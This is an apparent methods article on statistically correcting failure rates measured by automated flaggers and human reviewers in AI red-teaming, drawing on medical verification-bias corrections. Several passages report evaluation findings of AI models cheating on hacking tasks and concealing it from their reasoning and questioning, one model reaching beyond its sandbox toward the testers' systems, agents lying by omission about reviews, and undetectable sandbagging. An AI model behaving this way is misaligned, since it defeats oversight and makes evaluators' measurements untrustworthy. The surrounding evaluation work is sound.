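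The two findings are compatible because the tasks differed. In the image search, the target was clear but hard to find, and people stopped searching too early. The dots were all in plain view, but the boundary between colors was vague, and people shifted it. A hidden act of sabotage resembles the tool in the X-ray, while a mildly misleading progress report resembles the bluish-purple dot, so the same reviewer could miss the sabotage and become stricter about the progress report.

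A change in what reviewers count as failure would distort comparisons over time. If each new version of a model misbehaves less often, reviewers may gradually start to count milder conduct as failure, and the published failure rate could stay flat while the model improves. Testers can check for this by mixing transcripts from the old model into the new batch and comparing the new verdicts on them with the original ones.

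### Who the reviewers are

In the emissions experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. People skeptical of AI caught more of its errors than people favorable to it, but they also rejected more correct figures. About 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on these attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have shaped their answers. The researchers did not assign the attitudes, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the result.

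Local knowledge also affects reviewers' verdicts. The Canadian team in the earlier multilingual exercise evaluated Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal and the test was invalid there. A reviewer in a country where the work was still protected could have correctly reached the opposite verdict.

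Reviewers who work for the model's developer have a further reason to dismiss flagged outputs as false positives, because the company may prefer a low failure rate before a launch and they may know which verdict would delay it. Reviewers can also have reasons to confirm failures. People who invent an attack benefit if it succeeds often, and a safety team may want to show that it finds problems.

There is good experimental evidence of such an effect in forensic psychology. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 experts to assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The experts used standard scoring instruments, which suggests that a written rubric would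 not fully protect red-teaming verdicts either. Court cases are openly adversarial, though, so the effect could be weaker inside an AI company.

Hiring outsiders to read transcripts solves only part of the problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's role in the earlier multilingual exercise. Kenya's institute labeled the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis, but Singapore ran the tests and developed the annotation guide. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the study found no document giving it the right to repeat the evaluation. Reviewers in that position can disagree about individual transcripts but have no say in what counts as a failure.

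### What reviewer error does to the failure rate

Suppose the reviewers in the worked example confirm 95% of the 80 real failures among the flagged transcripts and 10% of the 297 false alarms. They would then confirm 76 real failures and about 30 false alarms, for a reported rate of 1.06%.

These reviewers produce a reported rate closer to the true rate of 1% than perfect reviewers would (0.80%), but only because two kinds of error happen to offset each other. The pipeline misses 24 real failures, 20 because of the flagger and 4 because of the reviewers, and the 30 false alarms that reviewers confirm roughly cancel these out. More than a quarter of the confirmed failures are therefore false alarms.

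The coincidence disappears when the true rate changes:

| True rate | Reported by perfect reviewers | Reported by these reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.30% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 0.80% | 1.06% |
| 10% | 8.00% | 7.87% |

These reviewers would still confirm about 30 failures for a model that never fails. If one model's true failure rate is 1% and another's is 0.1%, the reported difference is less than threefold instead of tenfold. Human review reduces the reported failure rate due to false alarms alone from 3% to 0.3%.

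If two such reviewers made independent errors, they would agree on about 84% of the flagged transcripts, with a kappa of about 0.60, and would look fairly reliable. The kappas of 0.7 to 0.8 in the deception studies are only somewhat higher, so error rates of this size are plausible for difficult transcripts.

Seeing the flagger's argument could lead reviewers to uphold more false alarms. If they upheld 30% of them instead of 10%, they would report a failure rate of 1.65% and conclude that 44% of the flags were correct, when the true figure is 21%. These extra errors would inflate the reported failure rate and also make the flagger look more trustworthy.

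### Reducing reviewer error

**Blinding** means hiding information that could influence the verdict. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in Indian languages, two native speakers labeled each response independently. The researchers removed the models' names and shuffled their outputs together, which stops reviewers from favoring a particular company's model unless they recognize its style.

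The flagger's verdict is hard to hide from reviewers who receive only flagged transcripts, because they know each one was flagged. Mixing in some unflagged transcripts makes the verdict harder to infer, but it gives reviewers more to read.

Reviewers can still use a model's help if they record their own judgment first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labeling what a text reveals about its speaker, showed people the model's output only after they had done so, and the output sometimes included things they had overlooked. A red team could do the same and keep each reviewer's verdicts from before and after seeing the output, using the first to measure the flagger's accuracy and the second to decide the case.

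**Double review** reduces careless errors, but its effect on the failure rate depends on how the team treats split verdicts. The next table assumes that each reviewer has the error rates above and errs independently of the other.

| Rule | Real failures confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 76 | 30 | 1.06% |
| Two reviewers, both must uphold | 72 | 3 | 0.75% |
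| Two reviewers, either may uphold | 80 | 56 | 1.36% |
| Two reviewers, a third decides splits | 79 | 8 | 0.88% |

Using a third reader when the first two disagree works best overall. It keeps nearly all the real failures, removes most of the false alarms, and gives the third reader only about 61 transcripts. The reported rate still moves away from the true 1%, because too few false alarms remain to offset the 20 failures the flagger missed.

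Extra readers, like extra judge models, help only if they make different mistakes, so the third reader should vote without seeing the earlier verdicts or discussing the case. Discussion is useful afterwards for finding out whether the rubric is unclear.

**Planted cases** are transcripts with known answers that the tester mixes in with the transcripts under review. They show how often each reviewer misses a failure or upholds a false alarm, and they can reveal when a reviewer's standards drift. Planting extra failures may also help reviewers stay alert when real ones are rare. The tester must remove the planted cases before calculating the failure rate.

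A few planted cases cannot measure a reviewer's error rate precisely. Outside labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten examples before starting. Such a quiz can screen out people who misunderstood the task, but someone who answers all ten correctly could still have an error rate as high as 26%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Planted cases also tend to be clearer than real ones, because the tester must be sure of the answer, so they probably understate reviewers' error rates.

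**An "undecidable" label** means reviewers don't have to guess when a transcript lacks the evidence to decide. The joint testing exercise had one for cases such as technical failures. Some annotators used it readily while others chose pass or fail anyway, so reviewers need a written rule for when to use it.

Testers have to decide how to treat cases that reviewers disagree on or find inconclusive. *Hippo* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, had two people check 200 of its judge's verdicts. It excluded five cases on which they disagreed and one that was inconclusive. The judge matched the human verdict in 183 of the remaining 194 cases, or 94.3%. This scores the judge fairly on clear cases but leaves out some of the hardest ones.

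Testers can account for undecided cases by reporting the failure rate as a range. If reviewers of the 377 flagged transcripts confirm 90 failures, reject 247 flags and cannot decide on 40, the confirmed rate is between 0.90% and 1.30%, depending on how many of the 40 are real failures. A tester who drops the 40 cases without mentioning them would publish only the lower figure.

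## Failures that were never flagged

Reporting undecided cases as a range accounts for uncertainty about the transcripts that reviewers read, but not for failures in transcripts they never saw. Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts can remove some from the list of failures, but they can't add failures that were never flagged.

Carefully reviewing only the flagged transcripts therefore makes the reported failure rate lower than the true rate. In the worked example, this review misses the 20 failures among the 9,623 unflagged transcripts.

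When CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating, its staff checked by hand every successful cheat they reported. On 40 hacking challenges, they confirmed three cases in which GPT-5 found the answer online and one in which o3 did. CAISI warns that "false negatives are still a possibility" and presents its charts as a record of detections, not a measure of how any model behaves. A model with no confirmed cases may never have cheated successfully, or it may have cheated in a way the search missed.

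### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors who screen for cancer usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they rarely learn how many patients with normal scans have cancer. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) describe a case where they have no choice, a scan for the spread of esophageal cancer. Doctors can take tissue from the bright spots on the scan, but if there are none, they don't know where to cut. Red-teamers, by contrast, can read any unflagged transcript if they have the time.

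The resulting verification bias was once widespread in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented screening program for 500 patients. Most patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal scans do.

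| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

A simple calculation uses only the 115 patients who had biopsies. Of the 55 with cancer, 50 had abnormal scans, so sensitivity appears to be 91%. Of the 60 without cancer, 35 had normal scans, so specificity appears to be 58%.

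Both figures are wrong because patients with normal scans are badly underrepresented among those biopsied. Most of these patients are healthy people whom the scan correctly cleared, but some have cancers that it missed, so leaving them out makes specificity look too low and sensitivity too high.

The correction has three steps:

1. For each scan result, calculate the share of biopsies that found cancer. This is 50 in 75 (67%) for abnormal scans and 5 in 40 (12.5%) for normal ones.
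2. Apply each share to all the patients with that scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones.
3. Recalculate sensitivity and specificity from these estimated totals.

The scan caught 67 of an estimated 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and cleared 350 of an estimated 383 healthy patients, a specificity of 91%. The uncorrected figures wrongly made the scan look good at finding cancer and poor at clearing healthy people.

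The method assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of who gets a biopsy does not depend on who has cancer. If the 40 patients who had biopsies after normal scans were chosen because they felt ill, cancer is probably more common among them than among the other 360, and the correction would overestimate the missed cancers. Choosing the 40 at random removes this problem.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, note that the adjustment fails if nobody checks any of the negative results, and they recommend checking a random share. This is hard to do in medicine. In their own data, only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests for prostate cancer had a biopsy, and doctors chose him because separate software had detected a lesion. One biopsy can only give an estimated cancer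 rate of 0% or 100% for the whole group.

The correction is also unstable when the checks find few missed cases. In the invented program, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a cervical cancer test. The study found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

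### Correcting the worked example

Suppose reviewers who make no mistakes read all 377 flagged transcripts and 962 of the unflagged ones, a random tenth. They should find about two failures among those 962. The next table compares what a tester would conclude from the flags alone, from pooling everything the reviewers read, and from scaling up the sample as Begg and Greenes do.

| | Flags only | Flags and sample, pooled | Flags and sample, scaled up |
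|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 82 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Specificity | 0% | 76% | 97% |
| Precision | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Failure rate | 0.80% | 0.82% | 1.00% |

An audit that reviews only flagged transcripts gives a sensitivity of 100%, because every failure it finds was flagged. It also gives a specificity of 0%, because every harmless transcript it finds was flagged too. A tester would notice that a specificity of 0% is absurd, but could easily mistake the 100% sensitivity for a good result.

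Precision is correct in all three columns. De Groot and colleagues explain that it stays unbiased as long as the decision to check a case depends only on the test result. If reviewers pick the most alarming flags to read, they will probably overestimate precision.

The tester can also calculate the failure rate directly, without first working out sensitivity and specificity. This stratified estimate treats the flagged and unflagged transcripts as separate groups and adds up the failures in each:

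base rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

The miss rate here is the share of unflagged transcripts that contain a failure, about 0.2% in the example. It differs from the share of failures that the flagger misses, which is 20%. In the example, the estimate is 0.0377 × 0.212 + 0.9623 × 0.0021 = 0.0080 + 0.0020, or 1.00%.

Even a low miss rate matters, because the unflagged group is about 25 times larger than the flagged one. If the miss rate were 1% instead of 0.2%, the unflagged transcripts would contain 96 failures, more than the flagger caught. The true failure rate would be 1.76%, and the flagger's sensitivity would be only 45%. Because the flagged transcripts would be unchanged, a flag-only review would still report 0.80%.

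The formula extends to pipelines with more stages. If a second judge filters the flags, as in the earlier example, the tester has three groups to sample:

| Group | Transcripts | Share with a failure | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld by the second judge | 131 | 55% | 0.72% |
| Discarded by the second judge | 246 | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| Never flagged | 9,623 | 0.2% | 0.20% |
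| Total | 10,000 | | 1.00% |

Reviewers must check the unflagged sample as carefully as they check the flags. Checking it less carefully leads to what medical researchers call differential verification bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of an arm-movement test for elbow fractures, in which patients who tested positive were to be X-rayed and the others telephoned about a week later. A phone call is likely to miss small fractures, which makes the test look safer than it is. But 181 patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway. Using those X-rays, de Groot and colleagues found that a negative result ruled out a fracture less reliably than the study had reported, and less reliably than the desired 97%.

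A red team would repeat this mistake if experts read every flagged transcript in full but only skimmed the sample of unflagged ones, or left that sample to another judge model. Reading the sample also can't reveal failures that leave no trace in the transcript, and METR thinks some sandbagging is like this.

### Checking only the disagreements

Some testers run two flaggers and ask people to read only the transcripts on which the flaggers disagree. This saves a lot of reading and focuses people's time on the doubtful cases. Medical researchers call the practice discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, when they use it to measure a test's accuracy. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

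The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains why. In its example, 220 people take both a new test and an imperfect comparison test. The last column shows how many really have the condition, which the researchers would not normally know.

| New test | Comparison test | People | People with the condition |
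|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A researcher using discrepant analysis gives a definitive test to the other nine and finds that the new test was right about eight of them. The researcher then assumes that both tests were right about the other 211. On that assumption, 46 people have the condition and the new test detected 45 of them, for a sensitivity of 98%. Agreement rises to 99.5%.

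51 people have the condition and the new test caught 44, so its true sensitivity is 86%. Most of the difference comes from the six people whom both tests missed. The researcher never looked at them because the tests agreed.

Because this method rechecks only the disagreements, it can raise the new test's measured agreement but never lower it. The FDA points out that even settling the disputed cases by coin flip would improve the result. With nine disputed cases, agreement would rise on average from 95.9% to about 98%.

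Checking only the cases where two tests disagree shows which test is right more often, but not by how much. The FDA says that to measure accuracy, researchers must also check at least some of the cases where the tests agree. For a red team, this means reading a random sample of the transcripts that neither flagger flagged. That group is usually the largest, and it may contain more missed failures than the tester expects because judge models make many of the same errors.

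### A gate that passed every conversation

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, checked what an automated judge had missed in tests of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Software generated the test conversations, each with five to nine customer messages. A language model judged every conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail gate decided whether the agent had failed. A human analyst then read all the conversations in full, including the agent's tool calls.

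In one batch, the analyst found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported a failure rate of zero, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

Zhang and colleagues caution that these results use different units and cannot be combined into a single figure. The 22% is a share of recurring problems, while the zero is a share of defects or of conversations. Sensitivity usually means the share of failing transcripts that get flagged, so the "one in five" in the title is not a sensitivity in that sense. Similarly, 23 defects in 100 conversations do not mean a failure rate of 23%, because one conversation can contain several defects.

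The two results are also hard to reconcile. Judging by the conversation numbers, the batch with the nine problems appears to be part of the batch of 100. Zhang and colleagues say the gate caught two of the nine, but a gate that passed all 100 conversations cannot have caught any. The two catches may have come from the judge's quality scores, which the software recorded separately.

These quality scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed every one. Much of the low detection rate therefore came from how the engineers had connected the system, not from what the judge could detect.

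The judge's rubric made this worse because it covered only customer intent, brand voice and personalization. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people eventually identified, such as losing track of the order or ignoring an allergy, fit no category in the rubric. The judge filed 113 of 114 notes about the shopping cart or order confirmation under brand voice.

Connecting the notes to the gate might have created a different problem, because many of the notes may have been false alarms. When two people independently read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge had suspected a bug in 57% of its 220 conversations. This comparison assumes that the two sets of conversations are similar.

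Other defects were hard to detect because the evidence was spread across several messages. In one test, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that receives only the final reply cannot detect whether the cart contains dairy. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases like this, so the system would probably catch a larger share of defects in conversations with ordinary customers.

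Human readers miss defects too. The two people who read the 80 conversations agreed on defects in only eight. They disagreed about another eight, and in seven of those, one reader had overlooked a real defect. A single person reading a sample of unflagged transcripts is therefore likely to underestimate the miss rate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reported rate of zero places no limit on the true rate unless people also read some transcripts. This is right for their gate, which could not respond to most of the defects, but not in general. If a flagger is known to catch 80% of failures and flags none of 100 transcripts, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 4%. The stratified estimate works in either case. With no flags, its first term is zero, so the whole estimate comes from the random sample of unflagged transcripts.

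### Failures that leave few signs

Flaggers often look for incriminating statements in a model's visible reasoning. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, suggests that this would miss many failures. AISI gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack and how, and counted any breach of those rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes.

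The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides for itself how much to write at each step. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it could not see their full reasoning. Questioning the models afterwards was not reliable either, because they did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

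AISI found the cheating with a language-model monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how much cheating it missed. AISI calls its rates "lower-bound estimates", but they are lower bounds only if false positives do not outnumber missed cases, and AISI does not give the monitor's false positive rate.

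The estimate of missed cheating may be too low, because people are more likely to have found the obvious cases, and those are probably easier for the monitor to catch too. Reviewing a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor passed would avoid this problem, if people read them closely enough to notice subtle cheating.

Evidence from outside the transcript can also expose a failure. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and this set off a security alert. Records of network traffic and file changes can reveal such actions even if a flagger misses them.

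Failures to act are even harder to detect. Transluce found that larger judge models could sometimes catch an agent "lying by omission", for instance by calling its code ready to merge when it had never started the required reviews. A judge can flag a forbidden command from a single line, but it has to check the entire transcript to establish that an agent never ran a review. Partly for this reason, Transluce chose not to measure behaviors such as laziness, so its published rates exclude them.

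### Whether unflagged transcripts are worth reading

*A Coin Flip for Safety* left unflagged responses unlabeled because labeling them would be "prohibitively inefficient". Most attacks fail, so people would have spent nearly all their time confirming refusals.

The argument is sound if the aim is to collect examples of failure. In the worked example, reviewers find a failure in about one of every five flagged transcripts but only one of every 481 unflagged ones. The argument is also sound if the aim is to measure precision, which depends only on the flagged transcripts. The researchers wanted to know how many of a judge's flags were wrong, and they could measure that from their labels.

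The same labels cannot show how often a model fails. In the worked example, applying the researchers' correction for precision to the apparent rate would give the confirmed rate of 0.80%, not the true rate of 1%. Because precision is never more than 100%, this correction can lower a rate but never raise it.

The researchers acknowledge that a model may look robust because its writing style leads judges to miss failures. Their correction cannot detect this. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of tests, but the flagger catches 80% of one model's failures and only 40% of the other's. Even if reviewers judged every flag correctly, the measured failure rates would be 0.80% and 0.40%, and the second model would look twice as safe. Reviewing a large enough random sample of unflagged transcripts from each model would show that the two fail equally often.

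## Calculating a corrected failure rate

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is the most direct way to find out what a flagger missed. Testers without such a sample can still correct the apparent rate if they know from earlier work how often the flagger errs. They can use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

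### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The derivation starts from the identity for the apparent rate. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives:

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × base rate

In the worked example, the first term is 3%, and each percentage point of real failures adds 0.77 points. To recover the base rate, the tester subtracts the 3% and divides by 0.77:

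corrected rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0077 / 0.77, or 1.00%, which is the true rate.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect flagger and 0 for one that flags harmless transcripts at the same rate as failures. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, and no correction is possible when J is 0.

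The corrected rate is only as accurate as the specificity estimate used to calculate it. The next table shows the corrected rate for different assumed specificities, with the apparent rate fixed at 3.77% and the sensitivity at 0.80.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.960 | −0.30% |
| 0.965 | 0.35% |
| 0.970 | 1.00% |
| 0.975 | 1.64% |
| 0.980 | 2.27% |

An error of half a percentage point in specificity shifts the corrected failure rate by about two thirds of the true rate, and an error of a full point can make it negative. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.70 or 0.90 instead of 0.80 gives a corrected rate of 1.15% or 0.89%. At a base rate of 1%, harmless transcripts outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so a small error in specificity has 99 times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity.

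### Putting an interval around the result

Testers estimate a flagger's error rates from a limited number of labeled transcripts (the calibration set), so the corrected rate needs an interval that includes this uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend one based on this approximation:

variance ≈ [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − b)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + b² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

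Here a is the apparent rate, b the corrected rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The flagger scored n transcripts. To measure its errors, people labeled m₀ harmless transcripts and m₁ failures.

Suppose the tester in the worked example measured the flagger on 1,000 harmless transcripts and 100 failures. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 2.4%. Almost nine tenths of the variance comes from estimating the specificity. Another 10,000 tests would barely narrow the interval, because they would not improve the estimates of the flagger's error rates.

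The interval seems to work as intended. In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labeled ones, Lee and colleagues found that it contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was, while an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it.

The same uncertainty makes it harder to certify that a failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on real failures into a limit on flags, then lower it to allow for chance and for mistakes in the estimated error rates. In the worked example, a 2% failure rate would produce an apparent rate of 4.54%. A tester who knew the flagger's error rates exactly could certify any model with an apparent rate below 4.20%, with about a 5% risk of passing one that fails 2% of the time. If the tester had to estimate the error rates from the labels described above, the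 apparent rate would have to be below 3.60%. The example model, at 3.77%, would not pass, although it fails only 1% of the time. Feng and colleagues found a gap of this kind for every practical method they compared.

### When failures are common

The correction is much more stable for common failures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Its software flagged 26.1% as having at least one security vulnerability. In a sample of 200 skills that people had labeled, the software caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and cleared 129 of the 137 harmless ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction raised the estimate only to 26.5%.

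The change is small because false alarms and missed cases nearly canceled out. With these error rates, they cancel exactly at a base rate of about 25%. Raising or lowering the specificity by half a percentage point would move the result to about 26.9% or 26.0%. This shift is nearly as large as the one in the worked example, but the conclusion would still be that roughly a quarter of the skills have a problem.

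The interval is still wide. Liu and colleagues report 23.1% to 30.2%, but their published counts imply about 21% to 31%. Because a correction adds noise as it removes bias, the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one, as shown in a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner that Fiedler cites. Liu and colleagues still needed the labeled sample to learn that the bias was small.

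### Corrections that use a sample from the same test

Suppose that reviewers who make no mistakes label a random 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. In a typical sample, the flagger marks 38 transcripts, of which 8 are real failures and 30 are false alarms. It misses 2 more failures among the other 962.

**Precision-only correction** multiplies the apparent rate by the share of flags that are real. In the sample, 8 of 38 flags are real (21%), so the result is 3.77% × 0.21, or about 0.79%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used this correction to compare attacks. The correction leaves out missed failures, but if the flagger catches the same share of failures from two attacks, the ratio between their rates is correct even though both rates are too low.

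**Prediction-powered inference** (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the flagger's average error and subtracts it:

1. Calculate the flagger's rate on the labeled sample, here 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%.
2. Calculate the human rate on the same sample, here 10 in 1,000, or 1.0%.
3. Subtract the difference, 2.8 points, from the apparent rate for the whole test. This gives 3.77% − 2.80%, or 0.97%.

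The tester doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity, because false alarms and misses both enter through the average error.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the tester decide how much weight to give the flagger:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagger's rate on the other transcripts − flagger's rate in the sample)

The estimator is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and doesn't use the flagger's output when λ = 0. The tester chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. In the worked example, this value is low, about 0.19, because most flags are false alarms. The resulting estimate is 0.99%.

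**The efficient-influence-function estimator** (EIF) is named after a branch of statistics that works out how small an estimator's variance can be in large samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for judge models. The tester uses the labeled sample to estimate the failure rate among flagged and unflagged transcripts, here 21% and 0.2%. Each of the 10,000 transcripts then gets its group's rate as a prediction. The EIF estimate is the average prediction plus the average remaining error in the labeled sample.

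With a yes-or-no flag, that remaining error is always zero, so the EIF estimator is the same as the stratified estimate from the previous section. It is more useful when a judge gives a score, as Petri's does from 1 to 10, because the tester can learn the failure rate for each score instead of choosing a cut-off. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with a three-level rating, learning a separate value for each level gave narrower intervals than assuming a straight-line relationship.

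### Which method gives the narrowest interval

The table below compares these methods on the sample of 1,000. The margins are approximate, at the 95% level and in percentage points, and are calculated from Chen and colleagues' variance formulas. They are rough at the 1% base rate, where the sample contains only about ten failures.

| Method | Estimate in the example | Margin if 1% fail | Margin if 30% fail |
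|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.00% | ±0.6 | ±2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.96% | ±1.5 | ±2.4 |
| PPI | 0.97% | ±1.2 | ±2.0 |
| PPI++ or EIF | 0.99% | ±0.6 | ±1.8 |

When 30% of transcripts contain a failure, every method beats the human labels alone. When only 1% do, Rogan–Gladen and PPI are worse than ignoring the flagger, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++ and EIF avoid this by giving the flagger little weight, but they narrow the margin of error by less than a tenth. A flagger helps more with rare failures if reviewers use it to choose which transcripts to read. The stratified estimate lets them read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the rest.

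Chen and colleagues reach a similar ranking. They prove that, in large samples, PPI never has a larger variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that PPI++ with the best λ matches EIF for yes-or-no verdicts. In their simulations, PPI++ and EIF intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as EIF intervals. Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased when people had labeled only about 20 of the 2,000 cases. The lowest base rate they simulated was 10%, so their results do not cover the rare failures that matter most in red-teaming.

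Another test of the methods used real votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, with people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons as labels. In some comparisons, the 90% interval for the uncorrected rate never contained the true rate. The PPI++ and EIF intervals contained it close to the intended 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information.

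Lee and colleagues got much narrower Rogan–Gladen intervals, 18 to 27 points wide, on other votes from the same website. Chen and colleagues used judges with J values between 0.14 and 0.46 and fewer than 50 labels each, which probably explains much of their poor result.

Even with a good judge, a tester may get a more precise estimate by using the human labels on a plain random sample. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a calibrated judge gives a smaller variance than the same number of human labels used alone. By their formula, if 1% of cases are failures, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be above about 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier task.

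In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would need fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check a random sample of answers directly. On questions with images, none would.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether calibrating it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as a direct check. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly everything. For the worked example, the same formula gives about five times as many labels as a direct check. Choi and colleagues also leave out the work of finding enough failures to measure sensitivity, which would be large when failures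 are rare.

### Labels from a different mix of transcripts

Unlike the other methods, Rogan–Gladen can use labels from a set with a different base rate, as long as the flagger's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Red teams often have such a set, like METR's collection, because people gather failures on purpose.

Suppose the labeled set contains 500 failures and 500 harmless transcripts. The flagger marks 400 of the failures and 15 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The tester then uses these labels to correct the apparent rate of 3.77%:

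| Method | What must match between the two sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 1.0% |
| Precision only | Share of flags that are real | 3.6% |
| PPI | Average error of the flagger | 12.3% |
| EIF | Failure rates among flagged and unflagged transcripts | 20.1% |

PPI's estimate is too high because misses outnumber false alarms in the labeled set. In that set, the flagger's rate is 8.5 points too low, so the tester adds 8.5 points to the flagger's rate in the real test, which was already too high. EIF does even worse because 17% of the unflagged transcripts in the labeled set are failures, compared with 0.2% in the real test. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a true rate of 50% and labeled sets whose rates ranged from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

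The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that testers use the same judge and prompt on both, but the error rates can still differ if the sets contain different kinds of cases. Similarly, a medical test may catch advanced disease easily and miss early disease, so its sensitivity depends on which patients take it, a problem known as the spectrum effect.

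A flagger's specificity can change in the same way. Suppose it wrongly marks 1% of plain refusals and 11% of harmless responses that discuss a dangerous topic. If 20% of a model's harmless responses discuss such a topic and the rest are plain refusals, the false positive rate is 3%. A second model, more willing to discuss these topics, might do so in 30% of its harmless responses, which raises the false positive rate to 4%. If the second model fails on 1% of tests, its apparent failure rate is 4.76%. Correcting that with the first model's specificity of 0.97 gives 2.3%, more than twice the true rate, even though the flagger treats each kind of response as before.

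A new attack can also change the mix of failures. If it produces subtler failures than those in the labeled set, the flagger will miss more of them, and the corrected rate will be too low.

### Sharing one calibration set across models

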